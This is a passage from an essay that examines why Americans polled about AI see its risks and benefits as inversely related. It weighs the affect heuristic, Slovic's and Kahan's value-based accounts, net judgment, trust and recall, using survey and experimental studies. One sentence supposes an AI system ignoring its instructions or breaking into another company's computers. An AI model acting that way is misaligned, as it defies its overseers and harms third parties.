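The failure matters for AI because some critics of the cautious majority might say that dread has made people ignore the odds of a catastrophe, and this experiment is now poor support for that claim. The finding that bad news about risk lowers judged benefit still stands, because it doesn't depend on how people treat probabilities and has held up in a separate large replication.

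### From mistaken estimates to policy

If feelings distort people's beliefs about risks and benefits, governments that follow public opinion will make mistakes. The American legal scholar Sunstein (2001) argued this in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected essays. He thought Slovic's own research showed why sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people".

Sunstein's case starts from errors that researchers can check. In one study he discusses, people learned that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year, then estimated the number of deaths from forty other causes. They guessed too high for dramatic, heavily publicized causes, such as tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and too low for less dramatic ones, such as stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein put much of this down to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging something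 more likely when examples come easily to mind. He didn't think the habit was foolish, since past events are often the best guide to future ones, but it can still lead to large errors.

These errors then affect government policy. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. Four of the public's five biggest health worries were nuclear waste, accidents at nuclear plants, hazardous waste dumps and factories that polluted waterways. The experts rated none of these as a high concern. They gave high ratings to indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, and to indoor air pollution, which the public ranked lowest. The agency was concerned that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's list more closely than its own. Sunstein expected the same of any democracy because officials respond to public alarm. A government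 may therefore spend heavily on cleaning up waste dumps that pose little danger.

Sunstein acknowledged that science leaves gaps, that it can't determine by itself what a society should do, and that experts have biases and agendas. Slovic disagreed with him more fundamentally, crediting ordinary people with a "rival rationality" that deserved respect. But Sunstein thought people were usually wrong about the facts, and that "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk".

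Sunstein's argument is harder to apply to AI than to radon. Scientists can estimate how many people radon kills, and a government can compare that number with the public's guess. There are no such statistics for deaths from AI catastrophes or for diseases that future systems will cure. The facts about AI that Sunstein wants governments to follow are largely in dispute. Many of the people who know most about AI also build it for a living, and on this view there is no reason to think their estimates are unaffected by their feelings.

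Feeling might also change a person's choice without changing either estimate. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that emotional reactions to a danger often differ from a person's considered view of it, and that the emotion then often determines what the person does. Many people with phobias know that there is little to fear in the situations they avoid, and many people without phobias worry more about plane crashes than about car accidents, although they know that plane crashes are very unlikely. Loewenstein and colleagues think this happens partly because feelings respond to things that a careful assessment leaves out, such as how vivid or immediate a danger is.

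Ben, the imaginary respondent who thought AI would do little good, could react in the same way. Once someone corrected his benefit estimate, he ought to want AI to go ahead. But if AI still frightened him, he might tell the pollster to slow it down anyway. His estimates would then be reasonable, but his choice wouldn't follow from them, so teaching him about AI's benefits would not be enough to change his answer.

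### Dread and enthusiasm about AI

Yudkowsky applied the affect heuristic to future technologies, including AI, years before pollsters were asking about the speed of AI development. He pointed out that people usually know very little about a technology that doesn't exist yet, which is when they would be expected to rely on a general feeling. He cited a study in which financial analysts judging unfamiliar stocks expected the riskier ones to have lower returns, as though each stock were simply good or bad. For familiar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to have higher returns, as ordinary economics predicts, because buyers pay more for safety.

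If people judge AI as they judge stocks, those who know more about it should be less likely to see its risks and benefits as inversely related. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) offers little support for this, since it reports the inverse relation among AI experts as well as the public.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit among AI experts as well as the public.

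Yudkowsky's main example was himself. When he first thought about AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology, he expected the most benefit from AI and felt no anxiety about it. He expected less benefit from biotechnology than from nanotechnology, but worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology. After working through the problems in much greater detail, he ranked the benefits about the same, but the more powerful technologies now seemed to carry the more difficult risks. One man's memory is weak evidence, and he overstated the results of Finucane and colleagues when he wrote that lowering judged benefit had raised judged risk. His story is still a useful reminder that enthusiasm can distort estimates of risk too.

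For AI, the affect heuristic predicts errors in both directions. Someone who dreads losing control of AI will expect fewer cures and less economic growth from it than they would if they judged those benefits separately. Someone who is excited about the cures, like the imaginary Cara, will underestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

In the replication, a short message about danger lowered judged benefit by about one point out of ten, which gives a rough idea of how large these errors might be. Ben put the benefit at 3 when the true figure was 8, and if his scale were the one in the experiment, it would take much more than a paragraph of bad news to cause an error that large. A one-point error would change the answers only of people who were nearly undecided. Someone who weighted benefit and risk equally, and put the benefit at 6.5 and the risk at 6, would want to go ahead, but would switch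 to caution if dread cut the benefit to 5.5. Years of films and headlines may have a larger effect than one paragraph, but participants in these experiments gave their second ratings straight after reading, so the results don't show what builds up over time.

Yudkowsky also warned that people who learn about biases but look for them only in their opponents reason worse than before. Anyone who uses the affect heuristic to dismiss the 73% who put safety first in the Reuters/Ipsos poll should also apply it to the 23% who put the race first, and to the people who build and sell AI.

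## The view that the choices express values

Slovic helped to discover the affect heuristic, but he doesn't think it discredits ordinary people's judgments of risk. In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, the Delft philosopher Roeser cites Slovic's claim that laypeople sometimes lack information about hazards, yet have a conception of risk that is "much richer than that of experts" and reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually omit. People who side with Slovic can accept that dread influences what Americans tell pollsters about AI, but they think it can also show what people care about, so an answer based on feeling may still be a good one. On this view, much of the majority for caution would remain even if everyone accurately understood AI's benefits.

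### Caring about more than the number of deaths

Experts often measure a hazard by how many people it is likely to kill in a year. Suppose road accidents kill 1,000 people every year, and a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, so by this measure they are equally risky. Many people would fear the technology more, because the disaster might be impossible to stop once it had begun and the survivors' grandchildren might still be living with the damage. Slovic thinks laypeople take account of catastrophic potential, lack of control, dread and effects on later generations, all of which a death count leaves out.

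Slovic and colleagues mention a similar idea from the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman. He noted that dread was associated with how voluntary, controllable, deadly and fair a risk was, and he included these qualities in a model of what he called "outrage". He thought the public and experts disagreed mainly because the public judged risks by outrage, while experts used figures such as death rates.

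Slovic defends the public's judgments of risk by arguing that reasonable people care about more than the number of deaths, and that their judgments reflect these other concerns. The public therefore isn't necessarily mistaken when it rates a hazard as riskier than its death toll suggests.

This gives Ann, the imaginary respondent who put AI's benefit at 8 and its risk at 4, a reason for caring three times as much about risk as about benefit. Suppose two of her four units of risk come from ordinary accidents, which she weights at 1, and the other two from a catastrophe that nobody could control. Her total for risk was 4 × 3 = 12, so she must weight the catastrophe at 5 (2 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 12). Her score is still 8 − 12 = −4, and she needn't have misjudged how likely the catastrophe is or how much good AI will do. If engineers convinced her that people could always shut AI down, she might lower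 the weight of 5 to 1, and her score would rise to 8 − 4 = +4.

But whether people could always shut AI down is a factual question, and Ann could be wrong about it. Slovic's argument supports the extra weight she gives to uncontrollable dangers, but not her belief that AI is one of them.

The argument also doesn't explain why people who dread a technology see less benefit in it. Caring more about catastrophes gives Ann no reason to lower her benefit estimate. Yet participants in the replication by Efendic and colleagues lowered their benefit ratings after reading only about risk. Slovic's defence therefore works much better for Ann than for Ben, who wanted to slow AI down mostly because he thought it would do little good.

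In *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, Slovic (2000) argues that people can't act rationally without feelings, but that feelings can also mislead them. For the first point, he relies on Damasio's patients, whose brain injuries spared their intelligence, memory and logic but weakened their feelings about the consequences of their actions. They could still analyse a problem, but they could no longer make decisions in their own interest. For the second, he cites young smokers, who misjudge the risks of smoking because they go by feeling. Slovic and colleagues add that advertisers deliberately manipulate people's feelings. People who want to sell AI, or to stop it, could do the same.

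### Emotion as a way of perceiving values

The Yale law professor Kahan offers a more ambitious defence of feeling in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*. He agrees that feelings come before judgments of risk, and he thinks this rules out the economists' picture, in which people weigh costs and benefits first and then feel afraid or relieved. But he also rejects what he calls the "irrational weigher" theory, which treats emotion as a poor substitute for a calculation that people have no time to do. According to his own "cultural evaluator" theory, people are often working out whether their values would gain or lose standing if the law treated something as dangerous, rather than calculating costs and benefits.

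Kahan takes his account of emotion from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as judgments of value. Grief is the fitting judgment when someone a person valued has died, and fear is the fitting judgment when their own well-being is under threat. A person who felt nothing in these situations would fail to notice something important. Kahan thinks emotion likewise lets people perceive which position on a risk fits their values, and that no amount of information, time or skill with numbers could replace it. If he is right, someone who judges a danger by how it feels may be reasoning well about what matters to them.

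Kahan's examples mostly come from American arguments about guns. After vivid news of a school shooting, people who value equality and community focus on the dead children and worry more about private gun ownership. People who value individual freedom and traditional authority focus on the staff, who couldn't stop the killer because the law barred them from bringing guns to school, and they worry more about gun control. He sees no reason to call either reaction a bias.

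He also cites a survey in which 87% of people who opposed stricter gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection, even if gun control greatly reduced crime. The effect on crime evidently didn't decide the matter for them. Similarly, some people may want AI slowed down because they hate the idea of machines making decisions for them, however many diseases AI might cure. Their answer would express a value but not a coherent trade-off, because it wouldn't change with their estimates of AI's benefits and risks. Anyone who uses Kahan's theory to defend the cautious majority may therefore have to give up the claim that the majority weighed the benefits against the risks.

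Kahan also has a different explanation for the inverse relation. He suggests that people form, or perhaps only report, whatever views of risk and benefit best express their attitude to an activity. The difference between forming and reporting matters a lot for AI. A woman who rates AI's usefulness two out of ten may believe that it is nearly useless, and she may be wrong. Or she may think it quite useful and use the scale to express disapproval. Her answer would then be a net judgment of AI, and telling her about new medicines wouldn't change it, because she already thinks AI is useful.

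The theory affects who should make decisions about risk. Sunstein wanted expert agencies to correct the public's errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, reply that a real commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing the public's perceptions as the product of limited time and brainpower. Kahan points out that experts know more than the public about how many people a hazard kills, but have no special knowledge of which values the law should express. For example, nuclear power troubles some people partly because it leaves later generations to deal with toxic waste, and an expert's estimate of the probability that those generations will find a solution doesn't address that worry.

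However, respect for emotions doesn't settle what a government should do. Huang (2008), in *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, welcomes the idea that emotions express culture because it allows for differences in how people of different ages, sexes and races perceive risk. But he notes that these differences can lead to disputes over whether the government should regulate a risk at all.

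### Roeser and moral knowledge

Roeser distinguishes two kinds of judgment about risk. One is about the size of the risk, and she accepts that intuition is a bad guide to that. The other is about whether the risk is morally acceptable, which no measurement can settle. She thinks people need intuitions and emotions to judge acceptability, so emotions have a legitimate place in decisions about technology. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, she argues that conventional, technocratic approaches overlook justice, equity and autonomy, and that taking emotions seriously brings them back into the debate. For instance, a person's unease about AI might reflect the fact that nobody asked for their consent.

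Roeser makes a stronger claim than Kahan. Kahan says that an emotion shows a person which position fits their own values. *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?* (Hayenhjelm, 2020) explains that Roeser thinks emotions can be true or false and give people access to moral knowledge. If one person feels thrilled by AI and another feels horrified, Kahan can say that both are responding rationally to different values, but Roeser has to say that at least one has missed something, or that each has noticed only part of the truth.

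Roeser therefore needs a way to check emotions. According to Hayenhjelm, Roeser would check them against reason and higher-order emotions such as compassion. In slides from a 2019 talk, Roeser also says that science and statistics must inform moral emotions, so that people don't ignore probabilities, and that moral emotions must inform decisions, so that experts don't ignore moral complexity.

The trade-off questions in polls are mostly about what is acceptable, and Roeser trusts emotion on such questions. But she requires emotions to be informed by the facts first, which is difficult when so many of the facts about AI are disputed. The nuclear power experiments also suggest that feelings may influence how people judge the facts.

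### What people made of nanotechnology

In December 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues, including Slovic, tested how people's values affect their response to a new technology. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) reports the results for 1,862 American adults, weighted to match the national population. Nanotechnology, which makes materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, suited the test because over 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about it.

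The researchers measured each person's values on two scales. One ran from hierarchical (comfortable with fixed differences of rank and role) to egalitarian. The other ran from individualist (everyone should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should meet everyone's basic needs). Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* lists the statements his team uses to measure these values, such as that the government "interferes far too much in our everyday lives".

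About 1,500 participants read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. About 350 others also read one paragraph on its potential benefits and one on its potential risks, in random order. The benefits paragraph mentioned food containers that kill bacteria, stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease. The risks paragraph mentioned particles that might be harmful to inhale and invisible monitoring devices that might threaten privacy. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether slightly or greatly. In the table, 1 means the risks greatly outweigh the benefits, 4 means the reverse, and 2.5 is the midpoint.

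| Participants | Description only | Description and balanced text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The balanced text made no difference to the overall average. But hierarchical individualists who read it were more favourable to nanotechnology than those who didn't, and egalitarian communitarians who read it were less favourable. Each person answered only once, so the study doesn't show whether individuals changed their minds.

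The effects were small. The gap between these two groups changed by 0.32 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and even the egalitarian communitarians who read the balanced text still saw slightly more benefit than risk on average. An average of fewer than 90 people of each type read that text. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass.

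Someone who shares Sunstein's view will see bias here. Everyone read the same text, so if it persuaded one group that nanotechnology was safer and another that it was more dangerous, at least one group must have read it badly. The researchers themselves use similar language. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) write in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that people seek out and assess information "in a biased manner" that reflects their cultural predispositions. Yet Kahan uses the same survey to argue that emotion helps people perceive what a technology means for their values.

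The wording of the question allows a simpler explanation. Participants judged whether risks outweighed benefits, so their answers depended both on how large they thought each was and on how much weight they gave it. Suppose two readers both estimate the benefit of nanotechnology at 5 and the risk at 3. The first weights them equally and gets a score of 5 − 3 = +2. The second, who cares twice as much about risks such as loss of privacy, gets 5 − 6 = −1. They disagree about nanotechnology even though they agree on the facts. Before reading, they may have given similar answers because they hadn't heard of the monitoring devices. This explanation supports the view that people's choices express their values, but the study can't confirm it because the researchers didn't ask for separate estimates of risk and benefit.

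Kahan argues that if emotion only fills in for missing information, it should matter less to people who know more. If it helps people see what a technology means for their values, it should matter more, because that requires some knowledge of the technology. In the survey, feelings about nanotechnology explained more of people's judgments, relative to influences such as gender, race and ideology, among those who already knew something about it. They also explained more among people who had read the balanced text.

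That result counts against the simplest version of the affect heuristic, but Kahan says it is "definitely not" conclusive. People who love or hate a technology may look for information about it, which would also link knowledge with strong feeling. Comparing people who did and didn't read the text avoids this problem, because the researchers controlled who read it. But the text might have given people more to feel strongly about. The team also hadn't clearly expected the result. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a working paper on the same survey, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues had guessed that better-informed people might rely less on feeling.

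AI hasn't yet divided Americans as sharply as Kahan's theory might lead one to expect. Individualists and hierarchists tend to dismiss the dangers of new technology and are more common among Republicans, yet in June 2024 equal shares of Republicans and Democrats preferred a careful approach to AI, though party is only a rough guide to these values. Most people's fear of losing control of AI may express a value they share across cultural lines. Or AI's political meaning may still be forming, and the wider gap between the parties in September 2026 may be the start of the split Kahan would predict.

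### Telling a value from a mistake

Slovic, Kahan and Roeser all face the difficulty of telling whether a feeling has revealed what someone values or given them false beliefs. Without a way to tell, people can call any answer a value or an error depending on whether they defend or criticize the cautious majority.

Some feelings are plainly mistaken. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. That feeling expressed no value, and the people who had it didn't really believe it. This suggests asking, as a partial test, whether people stand by a feeling after thinking about it. Ann would stand by her weights. If Ben learned that AI's true benefit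 was 8, he wouldn't stand by his estimate of 3. The test doesn't help with someone who never learns that their estimate is wrong.

Kahan replies that people can criticise an emotion by criticising the value behind it. He gives the example of patients who fear catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accept much larger risks from the operation. Their fear may express contempt for the people they associate with AIDS, and a court could reasonably refuse to honour it. This tests whether a value deserves respect, but it can't show whether Ben is wrong about AI's benefits.

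Kahan accepts that people of all cultures have an interest in getting the facts right. He proposes presenting facts in a way that doesn't threaten anyone's values. He says, for instance, that hierarchists and individualists are more open to evidence about climate change when nuclear power is among the proposed remedies. This may be good practical advice, but it makes his theory harder to defend. The seriousness of climate change doesn't depend on which remedy people have in mind, so if someone's view of the danger changes with the remedy, their values are distorting their estimate.

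Kahan and Rejeski describe a study of how people respond to different uses of nanotechnology. When the researchers emphasised that it could help against arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons, people thought nanotechnology itself was riskier. The researchers think that anxiety about arsenic and weapons spilled over onto the technology meant to protect people from them. This result is equally hard to explain as an expression of value. Other results from the study fit Kahan's theory better. When the researchers emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits, while egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When the researchers emphasised monitoring pollution instead, the pattern reversed. The balanced information about risks and benefits was the same each time, but people may reasonably judge a technology by what others will use it for, so this reversal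 looks less like a mistake.

Roeser separates the size of a risk from its acceptability, which gives a clearer answer in principle. Scientists check beliefs about the size, and emotions guide the moral judgment about acceptability. In practice, this division has the same problem as Sunstein's argument, because nobody can yet check most of the estimates that matter for AI.

The gun survey asked people to suppose that gun control greatly reduced crime and then asked whether they would still oppose it. This method doesn't depend on knowing the true figures. A pollster could likewise ask people who want AI slowed down to suppose that it would cure most cancers. Those who changed their answer would have shown that their choice depended on their estimate of the benefit. Those who didn't might have heavy weights, like Ann, or might reject AI whatever it offered. But some people may not really accept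 the supposition. Someone who has heard for years that gun control doesn't work may agree to suppose that it does and still answer as if it didn't.

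## The view that the correlation settles little

Sunstein and Slovic disagree about whether feeling misleads people, but both assume that it shapes people's judgments of risk. People who see more danger in a technology usually see less use in it. On a third view, this correlation doesn't by itself show that feeling shapes their judgments, because it could arise for several reasons, some of which involve no mistake about the technology's usefulness. Someone who takes this view can accept that the affect heuristic is real, but denies that the correlation alone shows whether cautious people underestimate AI's benefits or judge them well.

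### Answers that report the balance

Suppose a pollster asks a woman how beneficial AI will be. She expects it to cure diseases, but she also expects it to put many people out of work, so she answers "not very". She has weighed the benefits against the harms, and she may still have an accurate idea of how many diseases AI will cure.

Answers like hers can produce an inverse relation where none exists. Each of the four people in the table reports AI's risk honestly but subtracts it from the benefit before answering the benefit question.

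| Person | Benefit they expect | Risk they expect | Benefit they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The benefit and the risk that these respondents expect are uncorrelated, but their two answers have a correlation of −0.45 because they subtract the risk when answering the benefit question. If they also subtracted the benefit when answering the risk question, the correlation would be −1.

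Finucane and colleagues admitted that Alhakami and Slovic's 1994 study could not rule this out. That study linked the inverse relation to people's overall evaluation of an activity, but a person who had carefully weighed the pros and cons would also form an overall evaluation.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found some evidence for net judgment in a survey from the late 1970s, in which Slovic and two co-workers had 175 people rate 90 hazards. Gregory and Mendelsohn left out six hazards, such as warfare and terrorism, and used a regression, which estimates how one rating changes with another while the rest stay fixed. Although the risk question asked only about the risk of dying, people gave lower risk ratings to things that brought them more pleasure or brought society more economic gain. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that people find it hard to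 isolate the harm a thing does, and that their risk ratings already have some of the benefits subtracted.

The effect was fairly small. An item one standard deviation higher on pleasure was 0.19 standard deviations lower on risk, and the figure for economic gain was 0.14. Gregory and Mendelsohn used averages over all 175 people, so they couldn't tell whether any one person was subtracting benefit from risk. Both benefits were about twice as strongly linked to dread, at 0.38 and 0.28. The dread question asked for a gut reaction, so feeling may have connected benefit with risk here too.

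Affect theorists can answer this objection with the time-pressure experiment, in which hurried students had less time to weigh risk against benefit and yet showed a stronger inverse relation between them. But this counts against net judgment only if people find it harder to judge the balance than to estimate benefit alone, and Gregory and Mendelsohn's conclusion suggests the opposite. A student with five seconds to judge the benefits of pesticides may instead judge whether pesticides are good on the whole. Net judgment is then hard to tell apart from the affect heuristic, except that someone who gives a net judgment could name a higher benefit if a researcher gave them more time and a clearer question.

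A reviewer of the experiment suggested that the result might have arisen simply because hurried students moved the mouse a shorter distance from where it started. Finucane and colleagues replied that the scale had no starting point, and that there was no obvious reason shorter movements would make the correlations more negative.

Their other experiment, in which each message covered only risk or only benefit, doesn't separate the two explanations either. A student whose benefit rating is really a balance of benefit against risk will raise it on learning that the risk is low, as the affect heuristic also predicts. Both explanations also predict that students will raise their risk ratings on learning that the benefit is low, which did not happen in the replication.

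If people give net judgments of AI, anyone who uses their ratings to work out what they ought to want will count the risk twice. Ann, the imaginary respondent who put the benefit at 8 and the risk at 4, might report a benefit of 4 after subtracting the risk. A researcher who applied her weights to that figure would get 4 − 12 = −8 instead of her real score of −4, and might conclude that she had underestimated AI's benefits by half.

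### What people mean by "risky"

People may also hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", as Efendic and colleagues suggested. The inverse relation would then mostly reflect how people use these words.

None of the studies covered here tested this by changing the wording, but two sets of results can be compared. The 1978 study and its 2013 repetition defined risk and benefit carefully, and neither found much relation between them. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, used bare scales from "not at all risky" to "extremely risky" and "not at all beneficial" to "extremely beneficial". They surveyed 602 Swedes aged 19 to 35 about 64 activities and analysed the answers of 575. One group rated only risks, another only benefits and a third both.

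Skagerlund and colleagues found that people produce the inverse relation even when they don't rate risk and benefit side by side. Across the 64 activities, the correlation was −0.85 in the group that rated both and −0.86 between the two groups that each rated one. So separating the questions doesn't explain why the 1978 study found so weak a relation, but its careful definitions might. However, the two studies used very different lists of items, and people in Gregory and Mendelsohn's data also saw less risk in more useful things, even though their question defined risk as the risk of dying.

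Affect theorists can reply that time pressure strengthened the relation without changing what "risky" means, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the effect. The most likely answer is that people in a hurry read less carefully. If the vocabulary explanation holds for AI, a wary person might rate AI's benefits at 2 out of 10 but give about the same answer as everyone else when asked how many diseases it will help cure.

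### When the inference is sound

Sometimes the people who see less benefit in riskier things are right. Skagerlund and colleagues also gave their list to 41 students, who rated taking cocaine at 6.22 out of 7 for risk and 1.59 for benefit, and drinking water at 1.67 for risk and 6.04 for benefit. None of these ratings is a mistake. The argument that government bans make risk and benefit rise together doesn't apply to a list that includes cocaine and shoplifting, which governments ban. Some of the −0.85 correlation therefore reflects a real inverse relationship between the risks and benefits of the things on the list.

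This matters less for a poll about AI, where everyone judges the same technology. But people can also make reasonable inferences about a single technology. The message that made students think nuclear power was safer also described heavy federal monitoring of the industry. A student might reason that the government wouldn't go to so much trouble to keep the plants open unless they were worth having. The message about high risk described the need to guard the waste for thousands of years, and that expense is a reason to think nuclear power does society less good.

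Efendic and colleagues found that the messages changed the second rating largely by changing the first. The people who came to see more risk were the ones who came to see less benefit. Similarly, Finucane and colleagues found that when a message failed to change the rating it was about, the other rating also stayed the same 64% of the time, compared with 31% when the message worked. This would happen if people inferred the benefit from the risk, but also if they relied on a feeling, since a message that doesn't change the feeling should change neither rating.

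The time-pressure result is a better reply here than it was to net judgment, because inferring something about regulators or waste takes some thought, and hurried students should have done less of it. The instructions also told students that the technology had benefits the message would leave out, so they had no reason to treat the omission as evidence. A student who learned that nuclear power was very dangerous but still legal could just as sensibly have drawn the opposite inference, that it must be extremely useful.

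With AI there is a more direct reason for the two estimates to move in opposite directions. People can enjoy AI's benefits only if a catastrophe doesn't come first. Someone who thinks AI would bring benefits worth 10, but has a 1 in 5 chance of destroying civilisation before any of them arrive, should expect benefits worth 8. So the people most afraid of AI should have somewhat lower benefit estimates even if their judgment is perfect. This can't explain a large gap between two people who both think a catastrophe is unlikely, since a 1% chance lowers the figure only from 10 to 9.9.

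Other sound inferences about AI link its risks and benefits in opposite ways. If an AI system ignores its instructions, a reasonable person might expect it to be less useful in a hospital. If it breaks into another company's computers, they might conclude that it is more capable than they thought, and could do more good as well as more harm.

### Trust in the people who build AI

Hardly anyone can check for themselves what AI will do, so most people depend on what others tell them. AI companies tell the public that their systems will be safe and will cure diseases. People who trust the companies will tend to believe both claims and so see low risk and high benefit, while people who don't will tend to see the reverse. Trust would then be a common cause of the two estimates, even if neither group had strong feelings about AI itself.

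Trust predicts whether people want AI slowed down. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. The survey measured support for slowing AI with three statements about public campaigns and government regulation, and perceived risk with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The table shows the change in support for slowing AI, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in trust or perceived risk, after adjusting for age, gender, politics and other background differences.

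| | Trust measures only | Trust and perceived risk together |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 |

The figures for trust in AI and in its makers fell by about half once Bullock and colleagues included perceived risk, which was the strongest predictor. People who trust AI less tend to think it more dangerous (the correlation was −0.43), so much of the link between distrust and caution overlaps with fear of harm. Distrust may make people see more danger, or fear may make them distrustful, and a single survey can't show which. The survey supports the view that distrust is a source of caution, but it didn't measure perceived benefit, so it can't test whether trust produces the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit.

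Affect theorists could say that trust is mostly affect. A person who agrees with the statement "I trust chatbots" may simply like chatbots. That seems less plausible for trust in companies, which the survey measured partly by asking whether the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, put safety over profits. Someone can answer that from what they know about business. A general good feeling also doesn't explain the figure for government. After Bullock and colleagues adjusted for trust in companies, which often goes with trust in government, people who trusted the government more were more likely to want AI slowed down. Without that adjustment, there was almost no relation (−0.05).

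The time-pressure result is again a fair reply, because a student's trust in the chemical industry presumably doesn't change when the student is rushed. But people might rely more on trust when they have no time to think, just as they might rely more on feeling.

Whether trust leads to errors about AI depends on who deserves it. If AI companies exaggerate the benefits, people who distrust them have a better estimate of those benefits.

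### Examples that come to mind

A person who has read mostly about AI failures will remember harms easily and successes with difficulty. If they judge by the examples that come to mind (the availability heuristic), they will rate the risk high and the benefit low, even if their feelings play no part.

Two groups of researchers have compared this kind of recall with feeling. In *How do people judge risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012), students judged causes of death, including different cancers, by how many people they killed, how risky they were and how much it was worth spending to save a life. *How do People Judge Risk* (Efendić, 2021) reports that the number of cases students could remember among people they knew predicted their estimates of deaths better than their feelings did. Recall and feeling both predicted well what they would spend.

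Efendić, also a joint first author of the replication of the message experiment, then tried to change recall and feeling directly. The 143 American participants judged 11 causes of death, from Alzheimer's disease to fire. For each cause, a computer randomly chose whether to ask them to recall two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it, and whether to show them a picture, such as one of a car crash. When asked for eight people, participants gave higher estimates of annual deaths (a median of 30,000, compared with 25,000 when asked for two) and wanted to spend more public money to save one person (a median of $50,000, compared with $40,000). The pictures made no significant difference to either answer.

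This seems to favour recall over feeling, but the pictures barely changed people's feelings. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), they lowered ratings only from 18.5 to 17.4, and Efendić concedes that the experiment may have changed recall more successfully than feeling. Stronger pictures may work. Efendić and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which photographs of houses in flooded areas led people to judge the risk as higher, and a 2014 study by Siegrist and Sütterlin, who found that people rated nuclear power worse than solar power because they had worse feelings about it.

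Recall and feeling may also be steps in one process. In Efendić's data, people who remembered more deaths felt worse, and those who felt worse judged the risk higher, though the evidence for the full chain only just reached statistical significance. Finucane and colleagues suggested something similar in 2000, reasoning that the examples that come to mind may carry good or bad feelings.

Efendić's results also bear on the difference between estimates and weights. How many people die is an estimate, while how much to spend on saving one of them is closer to a weight. When Efendić used people's actual memories and feelings to predict their answers, memories predicted estimated deaths much better than feelings did, but only feelings predicted how much to spend. That would fit Slovic's view that feelings show what people care about. But it fits poorly with the experiment itself, in which asking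 people for more memories raised both answers.

No participants in either study rated benefits, so nobody has shown that recall causes the inverse relation. Recall is also a poor explanation of fear of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows anyone who has died in one. Pachur and colleagues found signs that people rely on feeling when they can't remember a case, but Efendić looked for the same effect and didn't find it. In 63% of the judgments people remembered nobody, and in those cases neither the pictures nor the number of deaths requested made any difference. Recall probably matters more for everyday effects of AI, such as a friend losing a job or a doctor catching a tumour with its help.

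### People who stop to think

If the inverse relation comes from relying on quick impressions, people who are good at resisting them should show less of it. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this with their 41 students at Linköping University in Sweden. They calculated each student's correlation between risk and benefit across the 64 activities. The correlations averaged −0.54 but ranged from −0.86 to −0.04, so some students hardly linked risk and benefit.

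The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who solved more puzzles had a weaker inverse relation, with a correlation of 0.44 between puzzle score and each student's figure. General intelligence explained some of this, but a correlation of 0.32 remained after Skagerlund and colleagues adjusted for it. Skill with numbers and probabilities no longer made a difference after the same adjustment.

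The affect heuristic predicts this sort of result, which fits badly with the idea that people infer benefit from risk by careful reasoning, because the careful reasoners should then show the strongest link. But with 41 students, the observed correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.57, and Skagerlund and colleagues themselves urge caution. A weaker link also isn't always more accurate, since a student who saw no relation between risk and benefit on a list that runs from cocaine to drinking water would be wrong.

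Knowing a lot about a subject is different from being reflective, and may not help as much. AI experts also show the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. They could be relying on feeling, giving net judgments, or reasoning soundly that AI's benefits depend on avoiding disaster.

### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person. The table lists them alongside the affect heuristic and, for each, a result that would favour it over the others.

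| Explanation | Is the benefit estimate wrong? | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | Yes, if feeling has moved it away from the facts | Changing how people feel about AI, without giving them any facts, changes how many cures they expect |
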